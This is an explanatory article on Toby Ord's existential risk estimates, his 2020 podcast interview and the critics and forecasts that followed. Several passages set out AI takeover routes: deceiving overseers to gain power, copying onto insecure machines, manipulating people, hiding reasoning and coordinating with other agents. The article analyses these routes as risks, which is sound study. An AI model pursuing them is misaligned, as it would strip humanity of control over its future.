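# Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk: The Precipice and the 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast

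## The interview, the book and what the numbers measure

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is a book about the dangers that could permanently destroy humanity's prospects and how likely they are. Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford University, put the chance of such a catastrophe within the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. The largest single risk, about 1 in 10, came from unaligned artificial intelligence, meaning AI more capable than humanity that pursues goals other than ours and takes control of the future.

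The book came out in the United Kingdom on 5 March 2020 and in the United States on 24 March. On 7 March Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) released an interview of more than three hours with Ord as episode #72 of the 80,000 Hours Podcast. The organisation 80,000 Hours advises people on how to do good with their careers. Robert Wiblin, its director of research, and his colleague Arden Koehler, who was then finishing a PhD in philosophy, interviewed him.

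Ord says he came to the subject reluctantly, having previously worked on global health and poverty. He founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, and helped start effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. He had also been a trustee of 80,000 Hours since it was founded, and Wiblin told listeners that he probably wouldn't be doing his job without Ord. The interview is therefore friendly, and although the hosts press Ord on particular numbers, the harder objections come from elsewhere.

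The figures soon reached policy circles. *Human Proof Our Global Governance System*, a United Nations University paper, repeats the 1 in 6 and compares it to the roll of a die. The Future of Humanity Institute, Ord's research centre at Oxford, announced a seven-page piece by him on existential risk in the UN's Human Development Report. In a 2023 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin said that *Our Common Agenda*, the UN Secretary-General's plan for his second term, referred to the book extensively.

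### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Potential here means all the futures humanity could still bring about, and keeping the best of them open matters most. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe.

Extinction is the most obvious existential catastrophe. A worldwide collapse of civilisation would also be one if humanity never recovered. So would a lock-in, where people survive but in a very bad world they cannot escape.

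This is a high bar. A war or a pandemic could kill billions of people and still not meet it if the survivors eventually rebuilt. Ord explicitly excludes new dark ages, even though they would be terrible. In the interview he pointed out that the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people without causing even a regional collapse of civilisation.

Koehler asked why the collapse of civilisation should itself be treated as the catastrophe, since people would presumably return to the low extinction risk of their distant ancestors and might live on for an extremely long time. Ord replied that a world without civilisation would end in either recovery or extinction. If extinction is more likely, he said, then the collapse was the event that decided human history and should count as the catastrophe. He thought recovery had a decent chance, because civilisation arose independently more than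 five times in different parts of the world. Wiblin objected that there has been only one industrial revolution, and Ord agreed that the level to which a society must recover needs more discussion.

Ord's definition also dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, when humanity loses its potential, even if the deaths come much later. For an asteroid, that would be the last day on which people could have launched a deflection mission or begun to store enough food. For climate change, the gap between that point and the deaths might be centuries. A catastrophe could therefore fall within Ord's hundred years while nearly everyone was still alive and few had noticed. He prefers this dating because it directs attention to the period when people can still act.

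### The table of risks

Ord gathered his estimates into one table. Wiblin read out only part of it. He left out environmental damage other than climate change, and he lumped the last rows together as everything else, at "about 1 in 30 or 1 in 20". Aird (2020), who worked with the research group Convergence Analysis, recorded all the rows in a public database of existential risk estimates:

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years | As a percentage |
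|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| **Total natural risk** | **1 in 10,000** | **0.01%** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
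| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| **Total anthropogenic risk** | **1 in 6** | **17%** |
| **Total existential risk** | **1 in 6** | **17%** |

Anthropogenic risks come from human action. Ord does not count even "naturally" arising pandemics as a natural risk, because modern society has changed how diseases arise and spread, most obviously through air travel.

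Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* explains much of what the less obvious labels cover. "Other environmental damage" includes overpopulation, the exhaustion of critical resources and biodiversity loss. "Other anthropogenic risks" covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. The "unforeseen" row is for dangers not yet identified. Together the last two categories come to about 1 in 19, which is presumably the source of Wiblin's 1 in 20 and is more than fifty times Ord's figure for nuclear war. Ord gives no separate numbers for the five kinds of danger under "other anthropogenic risks", but they share 2%, an average of 0.4% each. As Aird noticed, Ord must therefore be much more worried about at least one of them than about nuclear war or climate change.

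The rows sum to about 19%, slightly more than the stated total of 1 in 6, which is just under 17%. If the dangers are independent, the chance that at least one of them strikes is about 18%. The estimates are too rough for these differences to matter. It matters more that the total is concentrated in a few risks. Without AI, the remaining risk would be about 1 in 11, whereas leaving out nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and every natural risk together would barely change the total.

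The figures in this table measure only existential risk, so a danger with a low figure may still do great harm. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that climate change is far more likely to cause non-existential catastrophes than existential ones, and that these could leave humanity more exposed to other threats. Ord calls something that raises the total risk indirectly like this a risk factor. His main example is war between great powers. It has no row of its own, but he guesses that roughly a tenth of all existential risk this century would vanish if everyone knew the great powers would not fight each other.

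The AI row should be more clearly defined, given its importance. Ord mostly describes an AI system seizing control of the future, which he considers the most plausible route to existential catastrophe from AI. He also mentions people gradually handing over more power to AI systems, and the deliberate misuse of very powerful ones. Aird could not tell whether the 1 in 10 includes these other routes. If it doesn't, and they are not negligible, Ord's total for AI should be higher than 1 in 10.

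### Why 1 in 6 is not the chance of extinction

People often quote the 1 in 6 as the probability that humanity dies out. The episode's wording makes this mistake easy. Its introduction gives a 1 in 6 chance of humanity's future "being extinguished this century", its list of topics includes Ord's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, and Wiblin presented the whole table to Ord as extinction probabilities. The United Nations University paper also puts the chance of a "humanity-ending catastrophe" at 1 in 6.

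Ord replied to Wiblin that the 1 in 6 is his best guess at the chance that humanity fails to get through the century with its potential intact, whether by extinction, an irrevocable collapse or something similar.

The difference is largest for AI, which is also the largest risk by Ord's estimates. "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk," he told the hosts. He didn't rule out AI killing everyone, but he thought that even an AI that had gone badly wrong might not, since humans could well be the most interesting thing within its reach. People might live on as material for whatever goal it had, with no say in their future. Ord counts that as an existential catastrophe because the good futures would be gone.

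AI accounts for more than half of the total, and Ord does not divide the AI row into extinction and survival under AI control. So nobody can calculate a probability of extinction from his table. It must be lower than 1 in 6, and it might be much lower. Aird's database lists Ord's 17% beside a median of 19% from participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, but the two aren't directly comparable because the conference figure covers only extinction, and a slightly shorter period.

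The risk estimates cover only a hundred years. For the whole of the future, Ord gives humanity about a 1 in 2 chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually achieving something close to the best future it could have.

### The other headline number: 1 in 3

Ord's 1 in 6 includes his guess that people will notice the danger and do something about it. If humanity instead went on mostly ignoring these risks while its power grew, he would put the figure at about 1 in 3. Ord confirmed to Koehler that this business-as-usual case meant roughly the present level of effort, rather than no effort at all.

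Ord compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He said we will probably remove one, and could basically remove both if we "really got our act together". Removing one bullet halves the risk from 1 in 3 to 1 in 6. This reduction of about 17 percentage points, which Ord expects from human effort, is larger than the entire risk he assigns to AI. He wondered whether 1 in 3 should be the headline figure, since it comes closer to measuring what humanity could gain by acting.

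Ord expects a response partly because of how he thinks his two largest named risks, AI and engineered pandemics, will develop. He thought neither was likely to cause an existential catastrophe in the next year or so. As the technologies mature, he thinks, their power will become impossible to ignore, and near misses will alarm people who weren't persuaded by arguments. He also believes the arguments can persuade people if they are made well. Researchers in the field had tended to talk about, for example, a 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of saving 10<sup>15</sup> lives. Ord thinks almost anyone can understand that it would be bad to lose every tradition people have tried to protect, along with all the good they might still do.

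This is a forecast about politics, and the early evidence on it is mixed. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from almost four years after the book came out, Ord described covid as the kind of warning shot that should have spurred governments to act. Yet spending on defences against future pandemics was disappointingly weak in Britain and worse in the United States, and the sense of a common enemy lasted only a few months before people split along the usual national and political lines. The response to AI was stronger than Ord expected, he told 80,000 Hours. By mid-2023 the heads of three leading AI companies and a group of former heads of state had publicly called AI a threat to humanity's survival. But his halving of the risk depends on safeguards, which are harder to achieve than public statements.

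Ord did not lead with the business-as-usual figure because he found it hard to say what it meant. It is a probability conditional on certain trends, but that could mean the trends stay at their current level or continue on their current path. These differ whenever attention to a risk is already growing, as Ord believed it was. A plain probability avoids the problem because it is a best guess about what will happen, but it awkwardly requires Ord to predict whether people will follow the advice in his book.

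### How much weight Ord puts on the figures

When Ord discusses a particular danger, he tries to report figures that scientists would stand by, such as the chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across hits the Earth within a hundred years. That figure doesn't account for whether people could deflect the asteroid or survive the aftermath on stored food. The estimates in the table include his own judgement on such questions, which is why, he told Wiblin, he tried to keep them separate from the rest of the book.

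Ord felt it would be almost irresponsible to write a whole book about these dangers and describe them only as "serious" or "severe", when a reader might take those words to mean one in a million or one in ten. He gives numbers because readers will probably want to know what he thinks, but he does not think that reading his few pages on each risk obliges anyone to accept them.

Ord writes in the table's caption that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", and that readers should treat the estimates as giving the right order of magnitude. These two claims are almost the same, because the halfway point between neighbouring powers of ten on a logarithmic scale is √10, or about 3.2, as a commenter on Aird's post worked out. A factor of 3 either way still gives wide ranges, from about 3% to 30% for AI and from 1 in 18 to 1 in 2 for the total.

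Each figure is also an average. Ord supposes that someone far better informed than anyone alive would arrive at a particular chance of catastrophe from AI. He doesn't know what that chance would be, so he spreads his belief over a broad range and reports the mean. As he told Koehler, a little new evidence could therefore change the large estimates for the least understood dangers more than it could change the others.

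## How Ord reached 1 in 6, and 1 in 10 from AI

Ord used different methods for different risks in his table. He used humanity's long survival to bound the natural risks, and for nuclear war and AI he multiplied the chance of an event by the chance that it would be fatal. Most of the other figures are his judgement of how badly a danger could go in ways nobody has yet worked out. The survival argument is the most rigorous method, but it applies only to the smallest risks in the table.

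### Natural risk and the survival record

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 1% chance of wiping us out in each century, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.99<sup>2000</sup>, or about 2 in a billion. The natural risk has therefore almost certainly been lower than 1% per century.

The argument also covers undiscovered dangers, since an unknown natural hazard would have threatened our ancestors too. People learned of many natural hazards only recently. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that scientists confirmed in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters, and didn't propose until 1980 that one had killed the dinosaurs. He saw no particular sign that the list of known hazards was nearly complete. The argument requires that natural risk hasn't grown, and Ord thinks it has probably fallen. People lived only in Africa for about 130,000 of the last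 200,000 years, but they now live on many continents and grow many more kinds of crops.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turned this into a formal bound. They assumed a constant extinction rate μ per year, which makes the chance of surviving t years e<sup>−μt</sup>. They then asked how high μ could be before 200,000 years of survival became too lucky to believe. The answer depends on how much luck one will accept:

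| Survival record | Reject any rate that gives survival a chance below | Annual risk is below | Equivalent per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 14,000 | about 1 in 140 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 | about 1 in 870 |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 | about 1 in 8,700 |

Ord's table puts total natural risk at 1 in 10,000 per century, and only the last row comes close to that. In the interview he said 2,000 centuries of survival implied a risk below about 1 in 2,000, but even at 1 in 2,000 humanity would have had a 37% chance of lasting this long. Our own species' survival therefore isn't enough to establish 1 in 10,000. Ord also relies on the longer survival of related species and on what scientists know about particular hazards. He thinks only supervolcanoes, among these hazards, come close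 to 1 in 10,000.

Koehler was surprised to read that there is about a 1 in 200 chance of a supervolcanic eruption this century. If eruptions come that often, our ancestors lived through many of them, so most can't be deadly to the whole species. Ord's estimate of the existential risk from supervolcanoes implies that about one in 50 eruptions would be an existential catastrophe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite archaeological evidence that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption at Toba about 74,000 years ago, the largest of the past two million years.

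Wiblin objected to the whole approach because only survivors can ask the question. If there were thousands of planets with people on them and nearly all died out, the people on the last few would look back on an unbroken record and conclude that they were safe, however high the risk was.

Ord replied that a high risk would also shorten the record that survivors see. If half of all such species died out every century, almost everyone who ever wondered about this would live very early in their species' history, and it would be astonishing to find oneself 2,000 centuries in. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues made the same point with a model. If extinction typically comes after 1,000 years, but the ability to study one's own past typically takes a million years to develop, the rare species that develop it in time will do so after about 1,000 years on average, so they too will see a short record.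 In the simplest version of the model, this bias loosens the bounds by at most a factor of two.

Koehler raised the argument's weak point, that a much younger species perhaps couldn't have become clever enough to ask the question. If science always takes at least about 200,000 years to develop, every observer will see a record at least that long, so the record is no evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such fixed timing implausible. Artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This shows that the timing varies, but it hardly shows that science could have arrived within the first 10,000 years. Their better argument is that anyone who explains our survival as a fluke, at odds of hundreds of millions to one, can't reasonably rule out an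 equally improbable early start for science.

Ord told Koehler that the theory of these selection effects is very confusing, and that some versions of it might make trouble for him.

### Why the argument fails for human-made risks

Humanity has no comparable record of surviving its own technology. Ord counts about 50 centuries since the first cities and writing, and about two since the industrial revolution. Dividing one by the number of centuries gives a rough ceiling on the risk per century, which is 2% counting from the first cities and 50% counting from the industrial revolution. At 50% per century, humanity would have had a 1 in 4 chance of surviving the two industrial centuries so far, so its survival would not be remarkable.

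Ord argues that a person might start out thinking that both asteroids and nuclear weapons could plausibly wipe us out. Given humanity's survival record, they should give up the first belief, but the record is no reason to change the second. Ord does not infer from this that the risk is anywhere near 50%. The past is still somewhat reassuring. For example, our ancestors survived the change from a glacial period to the present climate, which suggests some resilience, though it is weaker evidence about a world hotter than today's.

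The argument also works better for extinction than for the other kinds of existential catastrophe, as Aird pointed out in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*. There was no civilisation to collapse for most of those 2,000 centuries.

Naturally arising pandemics fall somewhere in between. Modern travel spreads disease faster, but people now have antibiotics, understand germs, and live in far more places. Ord found it hard to say how these changes balance out, and he left the risk at about the same level as the natural risks, 1 in 10,000.

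### Nuclear war: 5% times 2%

For nuclear war, Ord multiplied a 5% chance of a full-scale war in the next century by a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. This gives 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, which is lower than he had expected before researching the book.

Ord gave the hosts no calculation for the 5%. It rests on a judgement about geopolitics, and the history he cites elsewhere could support a higher number. In April 2020 he told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with such risks, about a Soviet submarine in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. American ships were dropping practice depth charges to force it to the surface. Its captain mistook them for real explosives and ordered his crew to fire a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer consented. The flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. Snyder-Beattie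 and colleagues quote President Kennedy as putting the odds of nuclear war during the crisis at between 1 in 3 and even. Compared with that, 5% for an entire century looks low, although Ord is counting only full-scale wars.

In discussing the 2%, Ord described nuclear winter as the main known danger. Soot from burning cities would rise too high for rain to wash it out, cooling the Earth for years and ruining harvests. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who helped develop the theory, thought this could cause human extinction. Ord was most impressed that the scientists now working on nuclear winter disagree, although he would expect them to hold the most extreme views. New Zealand and the south-east of Australia have coastal climates and plenty of fish, and they aren't major targets. He couldn't see why industrial society would collapse there, even if it could no longer import microprocessors.

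The remaining 2% covers what the models leave out. A future arms race might produce ten or a hundred times as many weapons, perhaps because each side expected to lose 99% of its arsenal in a first strike. Fallout, which Ord thinks could not have killed everyone even at the Cold War's peak, might then threaten the whole species. A nuclear war might also do damage in some way nobody has considered.

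### AI: 50% times 20%

The AI figure has the same structure. Ord gave a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century. He thought that if they do, humanity has an 80% chance of coming through the transition still in charge of its future. That leaves a 20% chance of losing control, and 50% times 20% is 10%.

Ord based the 50% partly on what he knew about AI from a background that included a first degree in computer science. The figure also matched the typical view among AI experts and the results of public surveys. He said anyone with a very different number would need to justify it. The experts' view was reasonable support in 2020, but the public's agreement adds little, since most people have no special knowledge of AI.

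Ord based the 20% partly on an analogy with other animals. Humans control the fate of orangutans and blackbirds because of our intelligence and our ability to communicate and work together. If we built something that surpassed us in those abilities, we would lose the source of our control. Whether we kept control anyway would depend on whether the new system shared our values, and the researchers trying to ensure this were finding it extremely difficult and were "not that hopeful about it". Ord also cited an older argument from computer science that an agent trying to achieve almost any goal has reason to deceive people and take power from them, because they might otherwise get in its way.

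Ord answered the objection that software has no body by pointing out that Hitler and Stalin each began as one person and came to command a large share of the world's military power, mostly by manipulating other people. An AI could copy itself onto millions of poorly secured computers and then pay, threaten or entice people to act for it. In the book he describes one that builds a vast criminal underworld until it rivals a nation state. He offers this as one way an AI could take power using only abilities that humans have already shown.

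Koehler suggested that a danger this obvious might be self-correcting, since nobody would want to finish building a machine that was likely to ruin them. Ord was wary of relying on that, because nuclear strategists had seen mutual destruction as a benefit of their weapons. He also expected the arguments about AI to remain uncertain, with some developers putting the risk at 50% and others at 2%. Those who thought the risk was small would go ahead, under economic or military pressure.

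These considerations support a substantial risk, but not 20% specifically. Later in the interview, Ord described the chance that humans stop being in control as "somewhere between 5% and 95%". Multiplying that by his 50% gives a total of 2.5% to 47.5%. He said that an estimate of 2% for the century was not all that different from his own, because on such an uncertain question it wouldn't take much evidence to change someone's estimate by a factor of five. He would also worry much less if advanced AI only answered questions and nobody could or would turn it into an agent, in which case the comparison with a rival species would no longer hold.

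### Dangers without a known mechanism

Ord expected to show in his book that climate change could not be much of an existential risk, but he found this harder than he had thought. According to a paper in *Nature*, no amount of carbon dioxide could make the oceans boil away, but scientists were less sure about a "moist greenhouse" effect that might add 40 degrees. Ord thinks neither will happen. More ordinary warming is uncertain too. In 2020 the standard estimate was that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees, and scientists gave that range only about a two-thirds chance of being right. If emissions produce between one and two doublings, the range becomes 1.5 to 9 degrees.

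Even so, he knew of no plausible way for such warming to destroy humanity's potential. He looked at models of up to about 20 degrees of warming and found that substantial parts of the Earth would still be habitable. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, including Ord, wrote in an earlier paper that 20 degrees would make the planet "largely uninhabitable".

Ord's 1 in 1,000 for climate change comes mainly from the possibility that the models are missing something. His example is nuclear winter. People began discussing whether nuclear weapons could end the world as soon as they were built in 1945, but nobody proposed nuclear winter until 1982 or 1983. Researchers discovered it partly by studying other planets, including the dust storms of Mars, and could easily have missed it. Ord argues that those who feared nuclear weapons in the 1950s were being reasonable, although they hadn't found the right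 mechanism. He thinks the same could be true of an unprecedented change to the climate. This is a good reason not to put the risk at zero, but it would support 1 in 10,000 about as well as 1 in 1,000.

Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, mainly because of intent. Natural diseases evolve to spread, and kill their hosts only so far as that helps them spread, whereas someone who designs a disease as a weapon may be trying to kill as many people as possible. States have had large weapons programmes, but over the century Ord expects more of the risk to come from small groups or individuals, as advances in biology put dangerous abilities within reach of many more people. Wiblin found it reassuring that so few people have attempted mass murder on this scale. Ord agreed that this shows the motive is rare, but thought it would be little guide to a world in which a hundred or a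 thousand times as many people had the means.

Ord said he had held back "quite a lot" on this subject in the book to avoid giving anyone ideas. That was sensible, but it means readers can't fully check one of his largest figures. He acknowledged the problem and said people shouldn't simply trust those who claim to have heard frightening things.

The estimate for unforeseen risks, also 1 in 30, is the loosest. Ord imagined asking people 50 or 100 years ago to name the greatest dangers of the following century. They would have struggled to predict what he now considers the main ones, so he thought it a mistake to assume that today's list is complete. He also asked himself why the figure wasn't higher, and admitted that he might have "less ability to defend in that direction". Koehler suggested that a hundred years is a short time for an unknown danger to appear. Ord added that humanity may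 start to manage such risks better, whatever their source.

### Combining the risks

The rows add up to 19%. AI contributes 10 percentage points, engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks contribute 3.3 each, other anthropogenic risks 2, and everything else about 0.3.

Addition slightly overstates the total, because it double-counts the cases in which two catastrophes would have struck. If the risks are independent, the chance of escaping the four large ones is

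0.90 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 ≈ 0.824

and the small rows reduce this to 0.822. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 17.8%, against the 16.7% of an exact 1 in 6. The risks probably aren't independent, since a world that handled AI recklessly might well be reckless with biotechnology too. If bad outcomes tend to go together like this, they overlap more, and the total falls a little further towards Ord's figure.

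Risk factors are another way to divide the same total. Ord guesses that war between great powers accounts for a tenth of it. If so, removing the threat of such a war would lower existential risk by about 1.7 percentage points, or 1 in 60. That is about 170 times his estimate for all natural risks. It is also 17 times his estimate for nuclear war, so most of the reduction must come from other risks in the table. Ord explains that rival powers cooperate less and build more weapons. Risk factors can overlap, so they shouldn't be added to the table or expected to sum to the total.

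Ord thinks climate change matters more for how it worsens other risks than as a direct threat, and put its contribution at between 0.1% and 1%, which Aird takes to mean percentage points. He was sceptical of stories in which two separate disasters combine to destroy humanity, because two independent 1 in 100 events both happen only 1 time in 10,000. He found it more plausible that climate change would strain governments and so increase the largest risks. If it raised the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth, as he thought possible, it would add more than a percentage point, slightly above his own range.

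Ord still called the idea of risk factors dangerous. Almost any good cause lowers existential risk a little, so he worried that people would use the idea to justify whatever they already wanted to work on.

### Uncertainty and sceptical priors

Koehler noticed that Ord's estimate tends to be higher the less precedent a danger has. Ord agreed, and said this was mainly because precedent provides the evidence that a risk is low. Uncertainty about a threat can be the reason a risk remains, though people often treat it as a reason to relax. If scientists knew exactly how many people a nuclear winter would kill, and the number fell short of everyone, they could rule out extinction.

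She asked whether one should instead start with a conservative prior, a low probability assigned before considering the specific evidence, and move away from it only when the evidence is strong. Ord associated this with a traditional scientific attitude, in which anyone who predicts something radical has to prove it. He thinks this attitude may help science guard against bias and false positives, but he doesn't think a rational person forms beliefs this way. "You should take a realistic stance on everything," he said. If typical AI researchers give even odds that something will overtake human intelligence, he saw no reason to start by assuming that humans will almost certainly stay in control.

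Ord described his approach as ordinary Bayesian reasoning, in which people start with a prior and revise it as evidence comes in. With plenty of evidence, people with very different priors end up close together. There is little evidence about existential risk, so reasonable people can go on disagreeing, and their estimates depend heavily on their priors.

Koehler worried that this reasoning would justify too much. If uncertainty is a cause for concern, people should worry most about whatever they understand least, including things they have never thought of. Wiblin agreed that ignorance about something is alarming only if there is some clue that it is dangerous. Ord accepted this, and thought the clues for AI were the importance of intelligence to human power and the argument that goal-seeking agents have reason to deceive us. Without them, he would be "a lot less concerned". He had no general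 rule for deciding which possibilities deserve attention, and compared this to the unsolved problem in the philosophy of science of where hypotheses come from. His answer therefore supports his estimate for AI better than his estimate for unforeseen risks, where the only clue is how late people noticed earlier dangers.

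## Whether the estimates are too high, too low or too uncertain to state

Because there is so little evidence, people can accept most of Ord's facts and still reject his numbers. Estimates of the risk from AI alone range from about 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 2. Some people think nobody should state such figures.

### The case that Ord's figures are too high

Soon after *The Precipice* came out, one critic estimated the risk of extinction from an engineered pandemic by multiplying the chances of everything that would have to go wrong. A sufficiently deadly pathogen must be biologically possible (1%), someone must become able to make it this century (10%), someone must then make and release it (20%), and public health measures and medicine must both fail (10% each). The product is 2 in a million, compared with Ord's 1 in 30.

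The 1% figure is based on how extreme the pathogen would have to be. The deadliest disease that spreads readily between people, the Zaire strain of Ebola, kills about 90% of those infected. If 7,000 survivors could sustain the species, a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity to cause extinction. It would also have to spread before people noticed it, in every climate and among people of every age and genetic background. The critic doubts that one organism can have all these properties, because improving one tends to weaken another. Ord's book describes an experiment in which Ron Fouchier modified H5N1 bird flu so that it spread between ferrets through the air. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but none of the ferrets infected through the air died.

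These are good reasons to doubt 1 in 30, but they don't establish 2 in a million. The first step already assumes a pathogen with the right properties for extinction, which quarantine and medicine would probably fail to stop. Giving each of those defences a 90% chance of success counts the same difficulty twice. If we instead put the chance that the pathogen is possible at 10%, the chance that someone becomes able to make it at 50% and the chance of each defence failing at 50%, and leave the chance of release at 20%, the result is 1 in 400. That is over a thousand times the critic's figure and still less than a tenth of Ord's. The critic's calculation also leaves out a collapse without recovery, which Ord counts.

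On AI, the critic accepted Ord's 50% chance that machines will surpass humans this century, then gave a 10% chance to each of three further steps: the AI gains the power to take over, it has a reason to, and the result is extinction or permanent control. Multiplying these gives 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. The critic therefore disagrees with Ord only about the second factor, which falls from 20% to 0.1%.

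The critic argued that intelligence alone doesn't bring power. Human intelligence has hardly changed in 10,000 years, while human power has grown enormously through cooperation and accumulated knowledge. Hitler and Stalin, Ord's own examples, rose through political skill within existing institutions, and software without a body might struggle to inspire the same loyalty or fear. But the critic was discussing AI that outperforms people in essentially all human activities, which would include politics. The 10% for permanence also looks low, since a system that had defeated humanity would be well placed to stay in charge.

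The point about motive is better. Ord's argument assumed a system that tries to maximise some reward, but people often settle for what is good enough or follow habits. Whether AI will have dangerous goals depends on how people build it, and there is much more evidence about that now than in 2020.

### What forecasters and researchers expect

Superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions, are also much less worried than Ord. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 of them and 80 experts made forecasts and then spent months debating them in teams, which barely changed either group's forecasts. The median superforecaster put human extinction by 2100 at 1% and extinction from AI at 0.38%. The experts' medians were 6% and 3%.

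Unlike Ord's estimate, the experts' and superforecasters' figures leave out futures in which people survive under AI control. This could explain much of the gap between Ord and the experts. It is a less plausible explanation for the superforecasters' figure of 0.38%, because humanity would have to survive about 96% of AI catastrophes for that figure to be consistent with Ord's 10%.

In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts whose outcomes were known. The two groups had been about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. The median superforecaster had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI systems did it in July 2025. This weakens the case for deferring to superforecasters on the risk from AI, though someone who misjudged the speed of AI progress could still be right about whether AI will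 kill people.

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project involving Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting, in which AI systems estimate the risk of disasters caused by AI. The systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The chance of AI killing everyone would be lower still.

AI researchers are more worried. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them in which 38% to 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Critics said the survey's framing was biased towards alarm. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk and AI safety gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The outcome they were estimating is close to Ord's, but people who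 thought the risk negligible would rarely have joined the field.

### The case that they are too low

*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving 2026) puts the chance that we all die because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. He thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and he wants to pause AI development now. His figure is five times Ord's for AI, even though it leaves out futures in which people survive under AI control.

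According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the essay, Irving thinks an AI would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking into computers and moving between them, persuading people to act for it, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other AI agents. Companies deliberately train for very similar abilities, and he thinks the newest models increasingly conceal their reasoning. People can usually tell whether a model's work is good until models pass human ability. He expects a dangerous change after that, when models will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors.

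This is a serious argument that an AI could do it. But the 50% estimate depends just as much on what the AI would want and how people would respond, and Irving doesn't claim to be precise about either. He uses the coin flip to stress that basic disputes about AI safety remain unresolved. That would justify an estimate of 20% or 80% about as well, so his number is harder to defend than his case for acting before the disputes are resolved.

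An estimate can also be much more pessimistic than Ord's even if the percentage is similar. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade" above 10%. Ord's 10% covers a century and includes futures in which people survive.

| Who | What AI does | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
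| Ord, 2020 | Destroys humanity's long-term potential | 100 years | 10% |
| The critic of *The Precipice* | Causes extinction or takes permanent control | 100 years | 0.05% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2022 | Causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI forecasters, 2026, reported by Harford | Kills about a billion people | 2050 | Under 5% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Kills all humans | 10 years | Over 10% |
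| Irving, 2026 | Kills everyone | Outcome decided within 2 to 10 years | About 50% |

The mathematician Timothy Gowers began looking into extinction risk from AI because he didn't know how worried to be. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, and asked Gowers to advise his new institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) admits that he had avoided the subject partly for fear of moral responsibilities it might bring. In early 2025 his main objection had been that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill us. He now regards his old objections as first-layer arguments, to which people in the field have had replies for years, and he thinks anyone who dismisses the risk should at least have answers to those replies. He says he is far too uncertain to argue for a particular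 position, but he still thinks the stakes are high, because cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

### The case against giving a number

People in AI call the probability that AI ends in catastrophe "P(doom)". Harford doubts that swapping these figures helps anyone. Tetlock made forecasters accountable by requiring a measurable outcome and a deadline, so that anyone could later see who had been right. But nobody would be left to check a forecast of human extinction that came true. Forecasters can also produce an accurate number and still overlook the important question. Harford gives the example of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never seriously considered whether the computing would happen on mainframes or on laptops and games consoles.

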